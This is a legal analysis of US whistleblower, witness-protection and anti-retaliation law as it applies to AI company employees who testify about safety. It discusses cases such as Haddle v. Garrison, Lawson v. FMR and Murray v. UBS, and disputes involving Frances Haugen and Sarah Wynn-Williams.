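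Section 47(b) also covers legislative proceedings and other official proceedings authorised by law, so a witness before a California legislative committee can rely on it with or without a subpoena. Other states may give volunteers less protection. In *Vultaggio v. Yasko* (1998), Wisconsin's Supreme Court gave only a conditional privilege to a resident who had criticised a landlord at a city council meeting without a subpoena or an oath. A speaker can lose a conditional privilege by abusing it, for example by knowingly lying. A California researcher sued over testimony in another state may first have to argue about which state's rule applies.

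A privilege protects a witness less if it takes years in court to establish. California's anti-SLAPP law lets a defendant ask the judge to strike out a "strategic lawsuit against public participation" (SLAPP), a suit brought to punish someone for speaking on a public matter, early in the case. The company must then show that its claim has at least some legal and factual merit. A defendant who wins the motion can normally recover legal fees. New York strengthened its own anti-SLAPP law in 2020.

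### Where the immunity stops

Immunity from civil lawsuits does not protect a witness from prosecution for perjury. Partly for this reason, judges accept that the immunity will let a few liars escape paying damages.

The litigation privilege does not cover a press interview, even if the witness only repeats the testimony, because talking to the press does not usually advance the aims of the litigation. A California appeals court took this view in *Rothman v. Jackson* (1996), which concerned statements to the media by the singer Michael Jackson's representatives. The privilege also covers only communications, so it would not protect a witness for copying company files before the hearing.

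Contract claims are the most serious limit on this protection for AI staff, nearly all of whom have signed some kind of agreement. California courts have reached different conclusions, depending on the facts, about whether the litigation privilege bars a company from bringing such a claim at all. This is separate from whether a court will enforce a promise of silence against a witness, which the last section covered.

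The earliest case involved a technology worker, Gerald Dooley, who left the telecommunications company ITT in 1982. He became a consultant, at $600 to $800 a day, for a Panamanian company in a dispute with ITT over a telephone switching system, and answered 11 of his client's questions in a written report. In *ITT Telecom Products Corp. v. Dooley* (1989), Justice Agliano held that the privilege blocked ITT's tort claim over its trade secrets but not its claim that Dooley had broken his NDA. Agliano noted that nobody had claimed a court compelled Dooley to disclose anything.

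The state legislature later removed the privilege from some disclosures of trade secrets too, in section 3426.11 of the Civil Code. That section is aimed mainly at people who give unlawfully acquired secrets to a competitor, and it still allows private individuals to report improper activities by a business.

*Wentland v. Wass* went further than *Dooley* because the disputed statements appeared in papers filed with a court. Two investors had promised not to accuse Charles Wentland of wrongdoing in a property partnership, and to pay $30,000 if they did. In a later lawsuit about a different partnership, they filed an accountant's declaration that Wentland had withdrawn $269,000 from the first one without telling his partners. Wentland sued for the $30,000.

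In *Wentland v. Wass*, Justice Morrison (2005) let the claim proceed. He reasoned that judges should apply the privilege to a contract claim only if doing so would serve the privilege's purposes, such as access to the courts and truthful testimony. Wentland's claim did not depend on whether the accusation was false. The investors had sold their right to make it, and protecting them would have defeated the purpose of the settlement. But a judge may need evidence of earlier misconduct to decide a later case, and under *Wentland* the person who supplies it voluntarily may have to pay damages.

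The California Court of Appeal's decision in *Vivian v. Labrucherie* (2013) is a better precedent for witnesses. A deputy sheriff's former wife had agreed not to disparage him, then answered questions from his department's internal investigators, and he sued her for breach of contract. The court struck out the claim, partly because the agreement did not clearly forbid talking to investigators. It also held that the privilege applied because an official inquiry into police misconduct is a matter of significant public concern and needs candid answers.

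The state's Supreme Court later took up a dispute between two neighbours in a block of flats, partly to decide when the privilege defeats a contract claim. The neighbours had agreed "not to disparage one another", and one of them then filed a discrimination complaint and a lawsuit. In *Olson v. Doe*, Justice Liu (2022) resolved the case on a narrower ground, holding that the clause did not cover statements made in litigation. The agreement mainly set rules for how the neighbours should avoid each other, and it released no legal claims. A broad clause in an AI company's severance agreement might be harder to read this way.

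A subpoenaed AI researcher has the better argument under all these cases, because *Dooley* and *Wentland* concerned information that people chose to give. A volunteer at a legislative hearing would rely on *Vivian* and could argue that the safety of a widely used product is at least as much a public concern as one deputy's conduct. The company would reply that *Vivian* involved answers to an investigator's questions and an unclear contract.

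### Federal laws against threats and retaliation

Four federal provisions deal with threats before a hearing or punishment after it, and their coverage differs a good deal.

| Provision | What it forbids | Does testimony to a legislature count? | Can the witness sue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. 1505 | Obstructing a pending federal agency proceeding or congressional inquiry, corruptly or by threats or force | Congress only | No |
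| 18 U.S.C. 1512 | Using threats, corrupt persuasion or harassment, among other means, to prevent or influence testimony in a federal proceeding, or to stop someone reporting a federal crime to federal authorities | Congress only | No |
| 18 U.S.C. 1513(e) | Harming a person, including through their job, in retaliation for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a possible federal crime | No | No |
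| 42 U.S.C. 1985(2) | Conspiring to deter a witness from testifying in federal court, or to injure the witness for having done so | No | Yes, for damages |

Section 1505 would apply to a manager who threatened to ruin an engineer for cooperating with a Senate committee's investigation. The maximum sentence is normally five years. Section 1512 overlaps with it and carries sentences of up to 20 years for intimidation or corrupt persuasion, and up to three for harassment that keeps someone from testifying. It can also apply before a proceeding has begun, if the persuader has a particular proceeding in mind.

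Some attempts to keep a witness quiet are not crimes under section 1512. In *Arthur Andersen v. United States* (2005), the Supreme Court overturned an accounting firm's conviction for persuading staff to destroy documents before an investigation of Enron, its client, because the jury had not been required to find that the firm knew it was doing wrong. The Court observed that people may properly persuade others to withhold evidence, for example when a lawyer advises a client to claim attorney-client privilege. A company lawyer therefore commits no crime by asking an engineer to respect a valid privilege, but probably does by asking the engineer to fake a memory lapse.

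Both laws are limited to federal proceedings, so neither covers a hearing before a state legislature or a city council. States have their own witness-tampering laws, and some define a proceeding more broadly.

Section 1513(e), which Congress added in 2002, looks like the best fit for a dismissed whistleblower because it expressly covers "interference with the lawful employment or livelihood of any person". The maximum sentence is ten years. But the section applies only if the worker gave the information to a federal law enforcement officer and it concerned a possible federal crime. Telling a congressional committee about a reckless but lawful launch meets neither condition. Prosecutions over a dismissal are also very rare.

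Some workers have tried to sue over violations of section 1513(e) under RICO, the federal racketeering law, which allows private lawsuits over a pattern of certain crimes. A federal appeals court allowed this theory in *DeGuelle v. Camilli* (2011), brought by a tax employee who had reported alleged tax fraud at the consumer goods company S.C. Johnson. He later lost because a state court had already ruled against him. A single firing, without other related crimes, would not usually amount to a pattern.

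### Haddle and the right to sue

Section 1985(2) is the only one of the four that directly gives a witness a claim for damages. Congress passed it in 1871, when the Ku Klux Klan was terrorising Black citizens and their allies in the South and undermining the courts there. More than a century later, a worker in a health care fraud case used it to challenge his dismissal.

Michael Haddle was an at-will employee of Healthmaster, a home health care company in Georgia. Federal prosecutors were pursuing the company and two of its officers for Medicare fraud. Haddle obeyed a subpoena to appear before the grand jury, but it ran out of time to hear him. He expected to be a witness at the trial. A bankruptcy court barred the two officers from running the company, and Haddle alleged that they then conspired with a remaining officer to have him dismissed.

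The lower courts rejected Haddle's claim, reasoning that because his employer could dismiss him at any time, he had no legal right to the job and so had suffered no injury to "property". In *Haddle v. Garrison* (1998), the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Chief Justice Rehnquist explained that the law is directed at the intimidation of witnesses, and that tort law had long allowed people to sue outsiders who interfered with at-will employment. Losing the job was therefore an injury for which Haddle could seek damages.

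The decision helps only some witnesses. The relevant part of section 1985(2) covers federal courts, not legislatures or agencies. A separate part covers state courts, but the worker must show that the conspirators meant to deny someone the equal protection of the laws, which generally requires discrimination against a group. A conspiracy also needs at least two people, and some courts treat a company and its managers as a single person, so managers who plan a dismissal together have not conspired. In *McAndrew v. Lockheed Martin* (2000), the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia refused to apply that rule to the intimidation of federal witnesses, but its decision does not bind courts in California or New York.

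### Time off to obey a subpoena

Many states also forbid employers to punish workers for obeying a subpoena. In California, an employer may not dismiss or otherwise retaliate against a worker for taking time off to appear in court as a witness under a subpoena or other court order. This rule has been in section 12945.8 of the Government Code since January 2025, and the state's Civil Rights Department enforces it. Older guides still cite its previous location, section 230 of the Labor Code.

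The wording of these laws varies enough to change the result:

- New York's Penal Law, in section 215.14, makes it a misdemeanour to penalise a worker for being absent to testify under subpoena in a criminal case, if the worker told the employer beforehand. It does not cover a civil deposition.
- Section 92.57 of the Florida Statutes protects a witness who testifies under subpoena in a judicial proceeding from dismissal over the absence or over "the nature of the person's testimony". The worker can sue.
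- Section 52.051 of the Texas Labor Code covers valid subpoenas to appear in civil, criminal, administrative *and* legislative proceedings.

If a law protects only the absence, the employer can say that it dismissed the engineer for what they told the court, not for taking the day off. Florida's law forbids dismissal for that reason outright. In California, the engineer would need to rely on *Petermann*, or perhaps on section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, the state's general whistleblower law.

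### Testimony about lawful but dangerous conduct

Sections 1505, 1512 and 1513(e) protect a witness only if a prosecutor decides to act. An engineer threatened by a manager can report it to the FBI but cannot force a prosecution. The prosecutor would have to prove the manager's intent beyond a reasonable doubt, often when the company has a plausible business reason for what it did. Even a conviction would not necessarily give the engineer the job back.

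A worker who testifies voluntarily has the least protection, especially if the conduct they describe was legal. For example, an employee might accept a city council's open invitation and testify that managers released a model before the safety team had finished its tests, which no law required. Sections 1505 and 1512 do not apply because the council is not a federal body. Section 1513(e) does not apply because the employee has not told a federal officer about a possible crime, and section 1985(2) does not apply because there is no federal court case. The state laws on time off do not apply without a subpoena.

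If the employer then dismissed the employee in California, the employee's lawyer could quote Fox's remark about encouraging truthful testimony. The employer would answer that Petermann had been subpoenaed, and that it had never asked this employee to lie. In New York, *Murphy* would probably defeat even the *Petermann* argument.

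## Federal whistleblower statutes since 2002 and the AI companies they reach

The United States has no general whistleblower law for private-sector employees. Congress has passed separate statutes for particular industries or kinds of wrongdoing, often after a scandal. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the Labor Department agency that investigates many retaliation complaints, publishes separate guides to the laws on railways, pipelines, food, aviation, shipping containers and criminal antitrust violations, among others. Congress has not passed a whistleblower law for AI, although several bills would create one. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out that existing laws for private-sector workers generally cover specific forms of wrongdoing, and that most warnings about AI safety do not describe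 any of them.

An AI worker therefore has to fit a safety warning into a law that Congress wrote for another purpose. These are the most likely candidates:

| | Sarbanes-Oxley Act, section 806 | Dodd-Frank Act, section 922 | Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act, section 219 | Federal contractor statutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employers | Companies that must file public reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), their consolidated subsidiaries and their contractors | Any employer | Makers, importers, distributors and retailers of consumer products | Businesses with federal contracts or grants, and their subcontractors |
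| Subject | Mail, wire, bank or securities fraud; breach of any SEC rule; federal law on shareholder fraud | Violations of the securities laws | Violations of laws that the Consumer Product Safety Commission enforces | Waste, abuse or lawbreaking on a contract; a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety |
| Recipients | Managers; federal agencies; Congress | The SEC, in writing | The employer; the federal government; state attorneys general | Congress; inspectors general; law enforcement; managers; some others |
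| Testimony | In a case about a listed violation | In SEC investigations and cases | In a proceeding about a violation | To a court or grand jury |
| Deadline | 180 days, to OSHA | Usually six years, in federal court | 180 days, to OSHA | Three years, to an inspector general |
| Remedies | The job back, back pay with interest, other losses, legal fees | The job back, double back pay with interest, legal fees | The job back, back pay, damages, legal fees | The job back, back pay, damages, legal fees |

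None of the four statutes names state legislatures or city councils as recipients of protected disclosures. A researcher who testifies only to the New York City Council, regardless of subject, has no clear protection under any of them.

### Sarbanes-Oxley

In August 2001 Sherron Watkins, a vice-president of the energy company Enron, warned its chairman about the company's accounting. Within days an outside lawyer advised Enron on the risks of dismissing employees who made such complaints, and noted that Texas law did not protect corporate whistleblowers. Enron collapsed that December. Watkins testified to Congress in February 2002, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act became law in July.

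Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, codified at 18 U.S.C. 1514A, forbids a covered company from dismissing, demoting, suspending, threatening or harassing an employee for a protected disclosure. The text, which OSHA's *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)* reproduces, covers information given to "any Member of Congress or any committee of Congress". A researcher who goes to a single senator's office, without a subpoena or an oath, therefore has the same protection as a witness at a hearing. Section 1513(e), the criminal law on retaliation, covers neither disclosures to a senator's office nor testimony at a hearing.

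Testimony is protected only if the proceeding concerns one of the listed frauds or rules and someone has filed it or is about to. A deposition in a shareholders' fraud suit qualifies, but a deposition in a family's lawsuit over a chatbot that harmed their son usually does not, because the family's case is about negligence or a defective product.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act can protect employees who report suspected fraud even if they turn out to be wrong. OSHA's *Investigator’s Desk Aid to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX) Whistleblower Protection Provision* (2018) splits reasonable belief into two parts: the employee must actually believe that a violation has happened or is likely, and someone with the same training and experience could reasonably share that belief. The employee need not name a law. A report can also be protected if making it was part of the employee's job, which matters for safety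 evaluators because their work is largely to report problems to managers.

According to the same guidance, the fraud need not be against shareholders. In its example, an employee told managers that a work unit was deliberately overbilling clients, which could be wire fraud because the bills were based on electronically transmitted information. An AI company that knowingly gave hospitals false test results to sell them a model might commit the same crime, and an engineer who reported it would have a Sarbanes-Oxley claim even without mentioning investors.

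A worker has 180 days from the retaliation, or from learning of it, to complain to OSHA, and that time can easily run out during severance negotiations. The process is slow after that, because the complaint can go to an administrative law judge, a review board and a federal appeals court under the rule that OSHA (2015) issued. If the Labor Department has made no final decision within 180 days, and the worker did not cause the delay in bad faith, the worker can start again in federal court and ask for a jury. An arbitration clause signed beforehand cannot prevent this, because section 806 makes such clauses unenforceable for its claims. The *Whistleblower Rewards and Protections Wiki* of Zuckerman Law, which represents whistleblowers, cites jury verdicts of $11 million and $5 million, though these are exceptional.

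### Contractors and the employer's motive

The Supreme Court has twice widened the reach of section 806. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), Jackie Lawson and Jonathan Zang had worked for private companies that managed the Fidelity mutual funds. The funds filed public reports but, like most mutual funds, had no employees of their own. Lawson said she had raised concerns about overstated fund expenses, and Zang said his employer had dismissed him for pointing out errors in a draft filing. The companies argued that section 806 protected only employees of public companies.

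In Lawson v. FMR LLC (2014), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's whistleblower provision also protects employees of a public company's private contractors. Under a narrower reading, nobody who worked on the mutual funds in the case could have used the provision, because the funds had no employees of their own. Justice Sotomayor's dissent argued that the majority's reading could let a babysitter sue a parent who happened to work at the local Walmart, because Walmart is a public company. The majority did not set an outer limit because it considered the case a mainstream application of the provision.

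*Lawson* helps people who test models for a listed AI company but are paid by a staffing firm. OSHA requires a worker's report to concern conduct by the public company or on its behalf. A tester could therefore be protected for reporting that the AI company had misled its shareholders, but not for reporting that the staffing firm had cheated an unlisted client. It is harder to say whether a self-employed tester is an "employee." OSHA's definition includes former employees, job applicants and anyone whose employment a covered company could affect.

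*Murray v. UBS* (2024) concerned whether a whistleblower must prove that the employer meant to retaliate. Trevor Murray wrote research reports on mortgage-backed securities for the bank UBS, and SEC rules required him to certify that they reflected his own views. He told his supervisor that trading desk leaders were pressing him to skew his reports. UBS dismissed him soon afterwards, although he had recently received a strong review. A jury awarded him about $900,000, but an appeals court overturned the verdict because the judge had not required him to prove that UBS meant to retaliate.

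The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. A worker only has to show that the report was a contributing factor in the dismissal. The employer then wins if it proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. Hostility is irrelevant, and the Court observed that an employer could break the law even if it moved a worker because it believed he would be happier in a job without reporting duties.

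Murray still lost his award in February 2025, 13 years after his dismissal, when the appeals court ordered a new trial because of a jury instruction. The trial judge had told the jury that a contributing factor was one that "tended to affect" the decision to fire him. Two of the three appeals judges held that his report had to have actually affected the decision.

### Dodd-Frank and the written report to the SEC

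Congress added a second protection in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, after the financial crisis. It offers double back pay, a much longer deadline and direct access to court. For several years, workers who had missed the 180-day limit under Sarbanes-Oxley tried to use Dodd-Frank instead.

Paul Somers, a vice-president at the property investment company Digital Realty, said that it had dismissed him after he reported suspected securities violations to senior managers. He had not told the SEC before his dismissal, and he had not filed a complaint with the Labor Department. In *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against him because Dodd-Frank defines a whistleblower as someone who has provided information to the SEC. The SEC has since required the report to be in writing.

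The order of events therefore matters. Suppose a listed company dismisses an engineer for emailing a manager about a false statement to investors. She has only a Sarbanes-Oxley claim. If she had sent the SEC a written report the day before, she could also have had a Dodd-Frank claim, even if the company did not know about the report and dismissed her only for the email. The Court gave a similar example. The same reasoning should apply to an engineer who writes to the SEC and then testifies to Congress about the fraud.

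Dodd-Frank has one big advantage for AI staff, which is that the employer need not be listed. Securities fraud can occur in a private sale of shares. In 2018 the SEC accused Theranos, a blood-testing company that never listed, of raising more than $700 million by deceiving investors. But workers may have to take a Dodd-Frank claim to arbitration, since the Act has no ban on arbitration clauses for such claims and several appeals courts have declined to infer one. (A separate SEC rule stops companies from using contracts to keep people from contacting it, and became important in the dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements.)

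### How a stock-market listing changes the position

A company that wants to sell shares to the public files a registration statement with the SEC. Sarbanes-Oxley's whistleblower protection starts when the statement takes effect, normally a day or so before the first trade, and not when it is filed. Section 15(d) of the Securities Exchange Act then requires the company to start filing public reports, and that duty brings it under Sarbanes-Oxley.

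Staff at the older technology companies have had Sarbanes-Oxley's whistleblower protection for years. Microsoft was already publicly traded when the act passed in 2002, and Google, the predecessor of Google DeepMind's parent company Alphabet, went public in 2004. But American courts have generally refused to apply the act's whistleblower section to people employed abroad, so it may be of little use to DeepMind's staff in London.

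Sarbanes-Oxley came to cover staff at xAI, one of the newer AI companies, in June 2026. Elon Musk's SpaceX had acquired xAI, his AI company, before SpaceX listed its shares, as Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reported. The law covers a subsidiary whose figures appear in its parent's consolidated accounts, and Quartz (2026) reported that SpaceX had recast its past accounts to include the businesses it had absorbed, with AI as a separate segment. SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026), dated 5 June, still described the American registration as pending. The shares began trading on 12 June, according to Michigan Public (2026), so coverage began that week, by 12 June at the latest.

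The date is clearer for Anthropic. Anthropic (2026) announced that the SEC had declared its registration effective on 18 November, and trading opened the next day (see Scripps News, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*, 2026). When Anthropic began marketing the shares on 10 November, the registration was on file but not yet in effect. An employee dismissed that day would probably have had no direct claim under section 806, while one dismissed on 19 November could have had one.

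Jacob Coxon's testimony in New York came before section 806 covered Anthropic. The section would not have protected the testimony even if Anthropic had listed earlier, because a city council is not a protected recipient.

A harder case arises when an employee gives a warning before the company's listing and is punished for it afterward. The text forbids a covered company to dismiss someone because of a lawful act "done by the employee", and it does not expressly require the company to have been covered when the employee acted. The employee would have a good argument, at least if the warning described wire fraud, which can happen at any company. The employer would reply that Congress meant to protect reports about public companies.

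The section still does not cover OpenAI. The company submitted a confidential draft registration in June, according to *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026). In September, The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) reported that the company would not list that year. By 1 December, OpenAI had moved the listing to the first half of 2027 and was seeking up to $20 billion from investors, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

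If OpenAI told its private investors something false about its safety tests, an employee could report it to the SEC in writing and be protected from dismissal under Dodd-Frank. *Lawson* offers narrower protection, because OpenAI supplies listed companies such as Microsoft. An employee might have a claim for reporting that OpenAI was helping a listed customer deceive that customer's shareholders, but not for reporting that OpenAI had deceived its own shareholders.

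### Is a chatbot a consumer product?

The Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008, which followed a wave of recalls of toys with lead paint, seems at first to fit safety testimony much better than Sarbanes-Oxley does. Section 219, now 15 U.S.C. 2087, protects a worker who "testified or is about to testify" in a proceeding about a violation, so an employer cannot lawfully dismiss the worker over upcoming testimony. The text, in OSHA's *Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act (CPSIA)*, also protects employees who object to, or refuse to take part in, a task they reasonably believe would break one of the relevant laws. It covers reports to state attorneys general, which Sarbanes-Oxley does not.

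OSHA's *Investigator's Desk Aid to the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act (CPSIA)* (2020) gives the example of an employee of a toy importer who testifies at an administrative hearing about lead and choking hazards. It is less certain whether a legislative hearing is a "proceeding." The section separately protects giving information to the federal government, so a witness before Congress can instead argue that the testimony did that, but a witness before a city council cannot.

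The larger difficulty is whether the section covers AI companies at all. It applies to businesses that make or sell a consumer product, which in general means an "article", or a component of one, that someone produces or distributes for consumers to use at home, at school, in recreation "or otherwise". A worker could make several arguments that a chatbot fits:

- Millions of people use chatbots at home and at school, for the personal purposes that the definition describes.
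- The product need not be for sale. It is enough that a company distributes it for a consumer's personal use, so a free chatbot is not excluded for that reason.
- Congress listed the products that it wanted to leave out, such as cars, food and medical devices, mostly because other agencies regulate them. No other federal agency regulates chatbots in that way.
- At least one judge has treated a chatbot app as a product under state law. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, and a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims proceed so far as they concerned defects in the app itself.

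The company would mainly argue that software is not an "article", a word that usually means a physical thing. In *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission* (2015), a federal appeals court gave the word that meaning in a trade statute and held that it did not include digital files sent over the internet. OSHA's list of common consumer products does not include software. The list is only an aid for investigators, so the omission is weak evidence, but it suggests that officials had physical products in mind in 2020. The company could also cite *Garcia* itself, because the judge there separated the app's design from the ideas and expressions in its answers, and many safety complaints are about the answers.

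The physical-object argument is probably the stronger one for a chatbot that people use through a website. It fails for a talking toy, because the toy is plainly a consumer product and the language model inside it is arguably a component part.

Even if a chatbot counts as a consumer product, the employee must reasonably believe that someone broke a law that the Consumer Product Safety Commission enforces. That law need not be a safety standard specific to chatbots. Section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act requires a manufacturer to tell the Commission immediately when it learns of a product defect that could create a substantial hazard. An engineer could therefore say that the company knew its product was encouraging children to hurt themselves and failed to report it.

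A worker who reasonably but mistakenly believes that a product violates a safety standard can still be protected. OSHA describes a designer at a fashion house who tells the Commission that the fabric in a pair of running gloves breaks a flammability standard. The Commission finds that the standard does not apply to gloves, but the designer is still protected because the mistake was reasonable. However, the fashion house did make consumer products, and nothing in the guidance suggests that a worker who was reasonably mistaken about that would be protected.

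This could make claims easier for engineers at AI companies that also sell consumer hardware. Google sells phones and SpaceX sells home satellite dishes, so both probably count as manufacturers already. Their engineers could argue, like the glove designer, that they reasonably believed the law applied to the chatbot too. An engineer at a company that sells only software would first have to convince a judge that the software is a consumer product.

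A worker who gets past these obstacles has 180 days to complain to OSHA, as under Sarbanes-Oxley. If OSHA finds reasonable cause, it orders the company to reinstate the worker, and the company's objection does not automatically suspend that order. The worker can go to federal court within 90 days of receiving the Labor Department's findings, or if the department has not finished within 210 days. Unlike section 806 of Sarbanes-Oxley, this section does not ban arbitration clauses.

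### Companies with federal contracts

10 U.S.C. 4701 protects employees of Defense Department and NASA contractors, and 41 U.S.C. 4712 protects employees of contractors for most other federal agencies. These statutes come closest to protecting a warning about lawful but dangerous conduct, because they cover information that an employee reasonably believes is evidence of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". They also cover evidence of waste and lawbreaking on a contract. The employee can disclose this information to a member of Congress, a congressional committee, an inspector general or a court, among others.

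In 2025 the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to several AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and xAI. SpaceX is a major NASA contractor. The contractor whistleblower statutes do not expressly require the danger to come from work under the contract, so an employee of any company with such a contract could argue that they cover a warning about its public chatbot. The employer would say that Congress was legislating about government contracts and could not have meant to cover everything else a contractor does. The employee's argument is much stronger if the government bought the model that failed its tests.

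Both statutes make exceptions for work connected with intelligence agencies, and neither permits anyone to disclose classified information. An employee would also need to describe a particular danger, such as a filter that fails to block instructions for making a pathogen, because a vague fear about where AI is heading would not be "specific."

### The same warning with and without a statement to investors

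Suppose an engineer at a publicly traded AI company with no federal contracts emails her manager: "We released the model before the safety team had finished its tests." She later repeats this to a Senate committee. The company fires her a month after the hearing.

In one version, the company told investors in its latest annual report, "We complete our safety evaluations before every release." The engineer has read this and believes it is false. Her employer is covered, and she can make a protected report to either her manager or the committee. She can reasonably see a false statement in an annual report as securities fraud or a breach of SEC rules. She does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that its share price fell.

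The company would probably argue that she had complained about safety, not fraud. OSHA does not require any particular words, but her report has to be specific enough for the company to investigate the conduct she thinks is illegal. Adding the sentence "In our annual report, we tell investors the opposite" would make her email much stronger.

If the company has never published anything about when it finishes its tests, the engineer no longer has an obvious fraud to report, even though the release is just as dangerous and her evidence is just as good. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate the SEC's main rule against misleading statements. An omission violates the rule only if it makes the company's other statements misleading.

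Sarbanes-Oxley protects reports about a breach of any SEC rule, and some SEC rules require companies to describe serious risks to their business. If an unfinished test had revealed a flaw that could force the company to withdraw its main product, omitting the flaw from a company report might break one of those rules. She might also have an argument if the company lied to a customer about the tests. Without a fact like these, she has described a bad decision but no listed violation, so neither section 806 nor Dodd-Frank protects her.

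Real statements to investors often fall between these versions. On its website for investors, Anthropic describes itself as dedicated to securing AI's benefits and "mitigating its risks". The Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share* reported that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told investors in a video that the company had to make sure it addressed the risks "very carefully". Judges tend to treat such general assurances as too vague to mislead an investor. An engineer who is not a securities lawyer can still reasonably believe there was fraud, even if a judge would later reject the claim. But a missed test contradicts a precise promise far more clearly than it contradicts an aim.

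This gives companies an incentive to keep their safety commitments vague. A company that publishes exact commitments gives its staff more federal protection than one that promises nothing, and a lawyer who makes the annual report vaguer also makes the company's whistleblowers easier to fire.

If the engineer worked at OpenAI instead, section 806 would not normally protect her in either version while the company remained unlisted. She could use Dodd-Frank if the false sentence had appeared in papers for private investors and she had reported it to the SEC in writing before the company dismissed her. Her Senate testimony would not count as that report.

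## Social media employees who testified, 2021 to 2026

Many more technology workers testified about product safety after 2021. Most of the best-known witnesses came from Meta, which was called Facebook until October 2021. Meta is a listed company, so its staff already had the Sarbanes-Oxley protection that OpenAI's staff still lack.

Frances Haugen worked at Facebook as a product manager from 2019 until May 2021. Before leaving, she copied tens of thousands of pages of internal documents, including research suggesting that Instagram made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies. Her lawyers sent the SEC at least eight complaints comparing the company's internal findings with its public statements. They argued that Facebook had misled investors, since harm to teenagers is not in itself securities fraud. Haugen also gave documents to Congress and *The Wall Street Journal*, appeared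 on *60 Minutes*, and testified to a Senate subcommittee on 5 October 2021.

Sarbanes-Oxley covered Haugen's reports to the SEC and Congress, but not what she gave the press. Judges have sometimes excused whistleblowers who copied files for a report to the government, mainly when they took no more than the report needed. Facebook could have argued that Haugen took far more than that.

Facebook did not sue Frances Haugen. Five days before she testified, the company's head of safety, Antigone Davis, had told the same subcommittee that Facebook would not retaliate against the whistleblower for speaking to the Senate. Davis did not make the same promise about sharing documents or speaking to the press. After the hearing, the company said that Haugen had worked there for less than two years and had never attended a decision-making meeting with top executives. It also restricted access to some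 internal discussions of safety.

Haugen was better placed than most witnesses to take the risk. Lawyers with whistleblower experience represented her, and she told *The New York Times* that she was financially secure because she had bought cryptocurrency at the right time.

Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former head of security, reportedly settled a pay dispute with the company for about $7 million in June 2022. He agreed not to disparage Twitter, except in congressional hearings and whistleblower complaints to the government. That September, he told the Senate that Twitter had misled regulators about its security. Twitter said it had dismissed him for poor performance. Because of the exceptions, it could not easily have claimed that his testimony breached the agreement.

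### Sarah Wynn-Williams's severance agreement

Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former New Zealand diplomat, was Facebook's director of global public policy until the company dismissed her in August 2017. Meta says it dismissed her for poor performance and "toxic behavior". She says the company dismissed her while she was gathering evidence that her supervisor had sexually harassed her. An internal investigation had already cleared him.

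Wynn-Williams signed a severance agreement two weeks after her dismissal, which she quotes in her *Complaint* (2026). She promised not to make "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments" to anyone about the company, its staff, its products or her departure. The clause exempts good-faith opinions offered in her later work, but only if they are not disparaging. Another clause requires disputes about the agreement to go to arbitration.

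Meta says she accepted these terms in return for $780,000, according to Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*. She says she signed under duress. She was still recovering from a childbirth that had nearly killed her and needed the health insurance, and Facebook owed her more than $300,000 for business expenses, including Mark Zuckerberg's hotel rooms.

She kept largely quiet for years. In April 2024, she sent the SEC a 78-page report alleging, among other things, that the company had given Congress false testimony about its dealings with China. She also wrote a memoir, *Careless People*, which Macmillan scheduled for publication on 11 March 2025.

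Meta went to arbitration four days before Wynn-Williams's book was published. An emergency arbitrator, Nicholas Gowen, held a hearing without Wynn-Williams, who says Meta had sent the notice to an email address it knew she no longer used. On 12 March he ordered her to stop criticising Meta and promoting the book, and to retract her earlier criticisms as far as she could. The order applies "regardless of whether Ms. Wynn-Williams believes her statements are true or false".

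Gowen had not decided whether anything in the book was false, and the non-disparagement clause did not require him to. A Meta spokesman nonetheless said the ruling showed that the "false and defamatory book should never have been published", Insurance Journal (2025) reported. Macmillan pointed out to Fortune (2025) that the order "makes no reference to the claims" in the book.

Meta has also overstated how final the decision was. It told Fortune (2026) that an arbitrator had "already ruled" that she broke the agreement. But according to KQED, the arbitrator, Gowen, found that Meta had established "a likelihood of success", the usual test for a temporary order. A second arbitrator took over the case in May 2025 to decide whether she had broken the agreement.

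### What the arbitrator said about lawmakers

Wynn-Williams asked Gowen to lift the order, and he refused on 31 March 2025. Wynn-Williams's *Motion to Vacate Interim Arbitration Award and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) quotes his remark that she "is not permitted to engage in informal discussions with legislators", whether American or European. He reasoned that the legislators or their aides might repeat her allegations to the public.

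Nine days later she testified about Meta to a Senate subcommittee. Gowen's objection was to *informal* discussions, which suggests that he saw formal testimony differently. Meta declined to comment when a reporter asked whether it would seek sanctions over the testimony.

In arbitration, Meta seeks $50,000 for each breach of the non-disparagement clause, plus other damages and her profits from book sales linked to the breaches. She does not allege that Meta has asked for money over the Senate hearing. Meta's later requests for sanctions concern public events in Britain.

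In March 2026 Meta asked the second arbitrator to fine her $1,500 for each alleged violation of the temporary order. She had spoken at several events about AI and digital warfare, and says she never mentioned Meta or the book. Meta relied largely on other people's actions, such as displaying or selling the book. One of its lawyers had attended an event and taken photographs.

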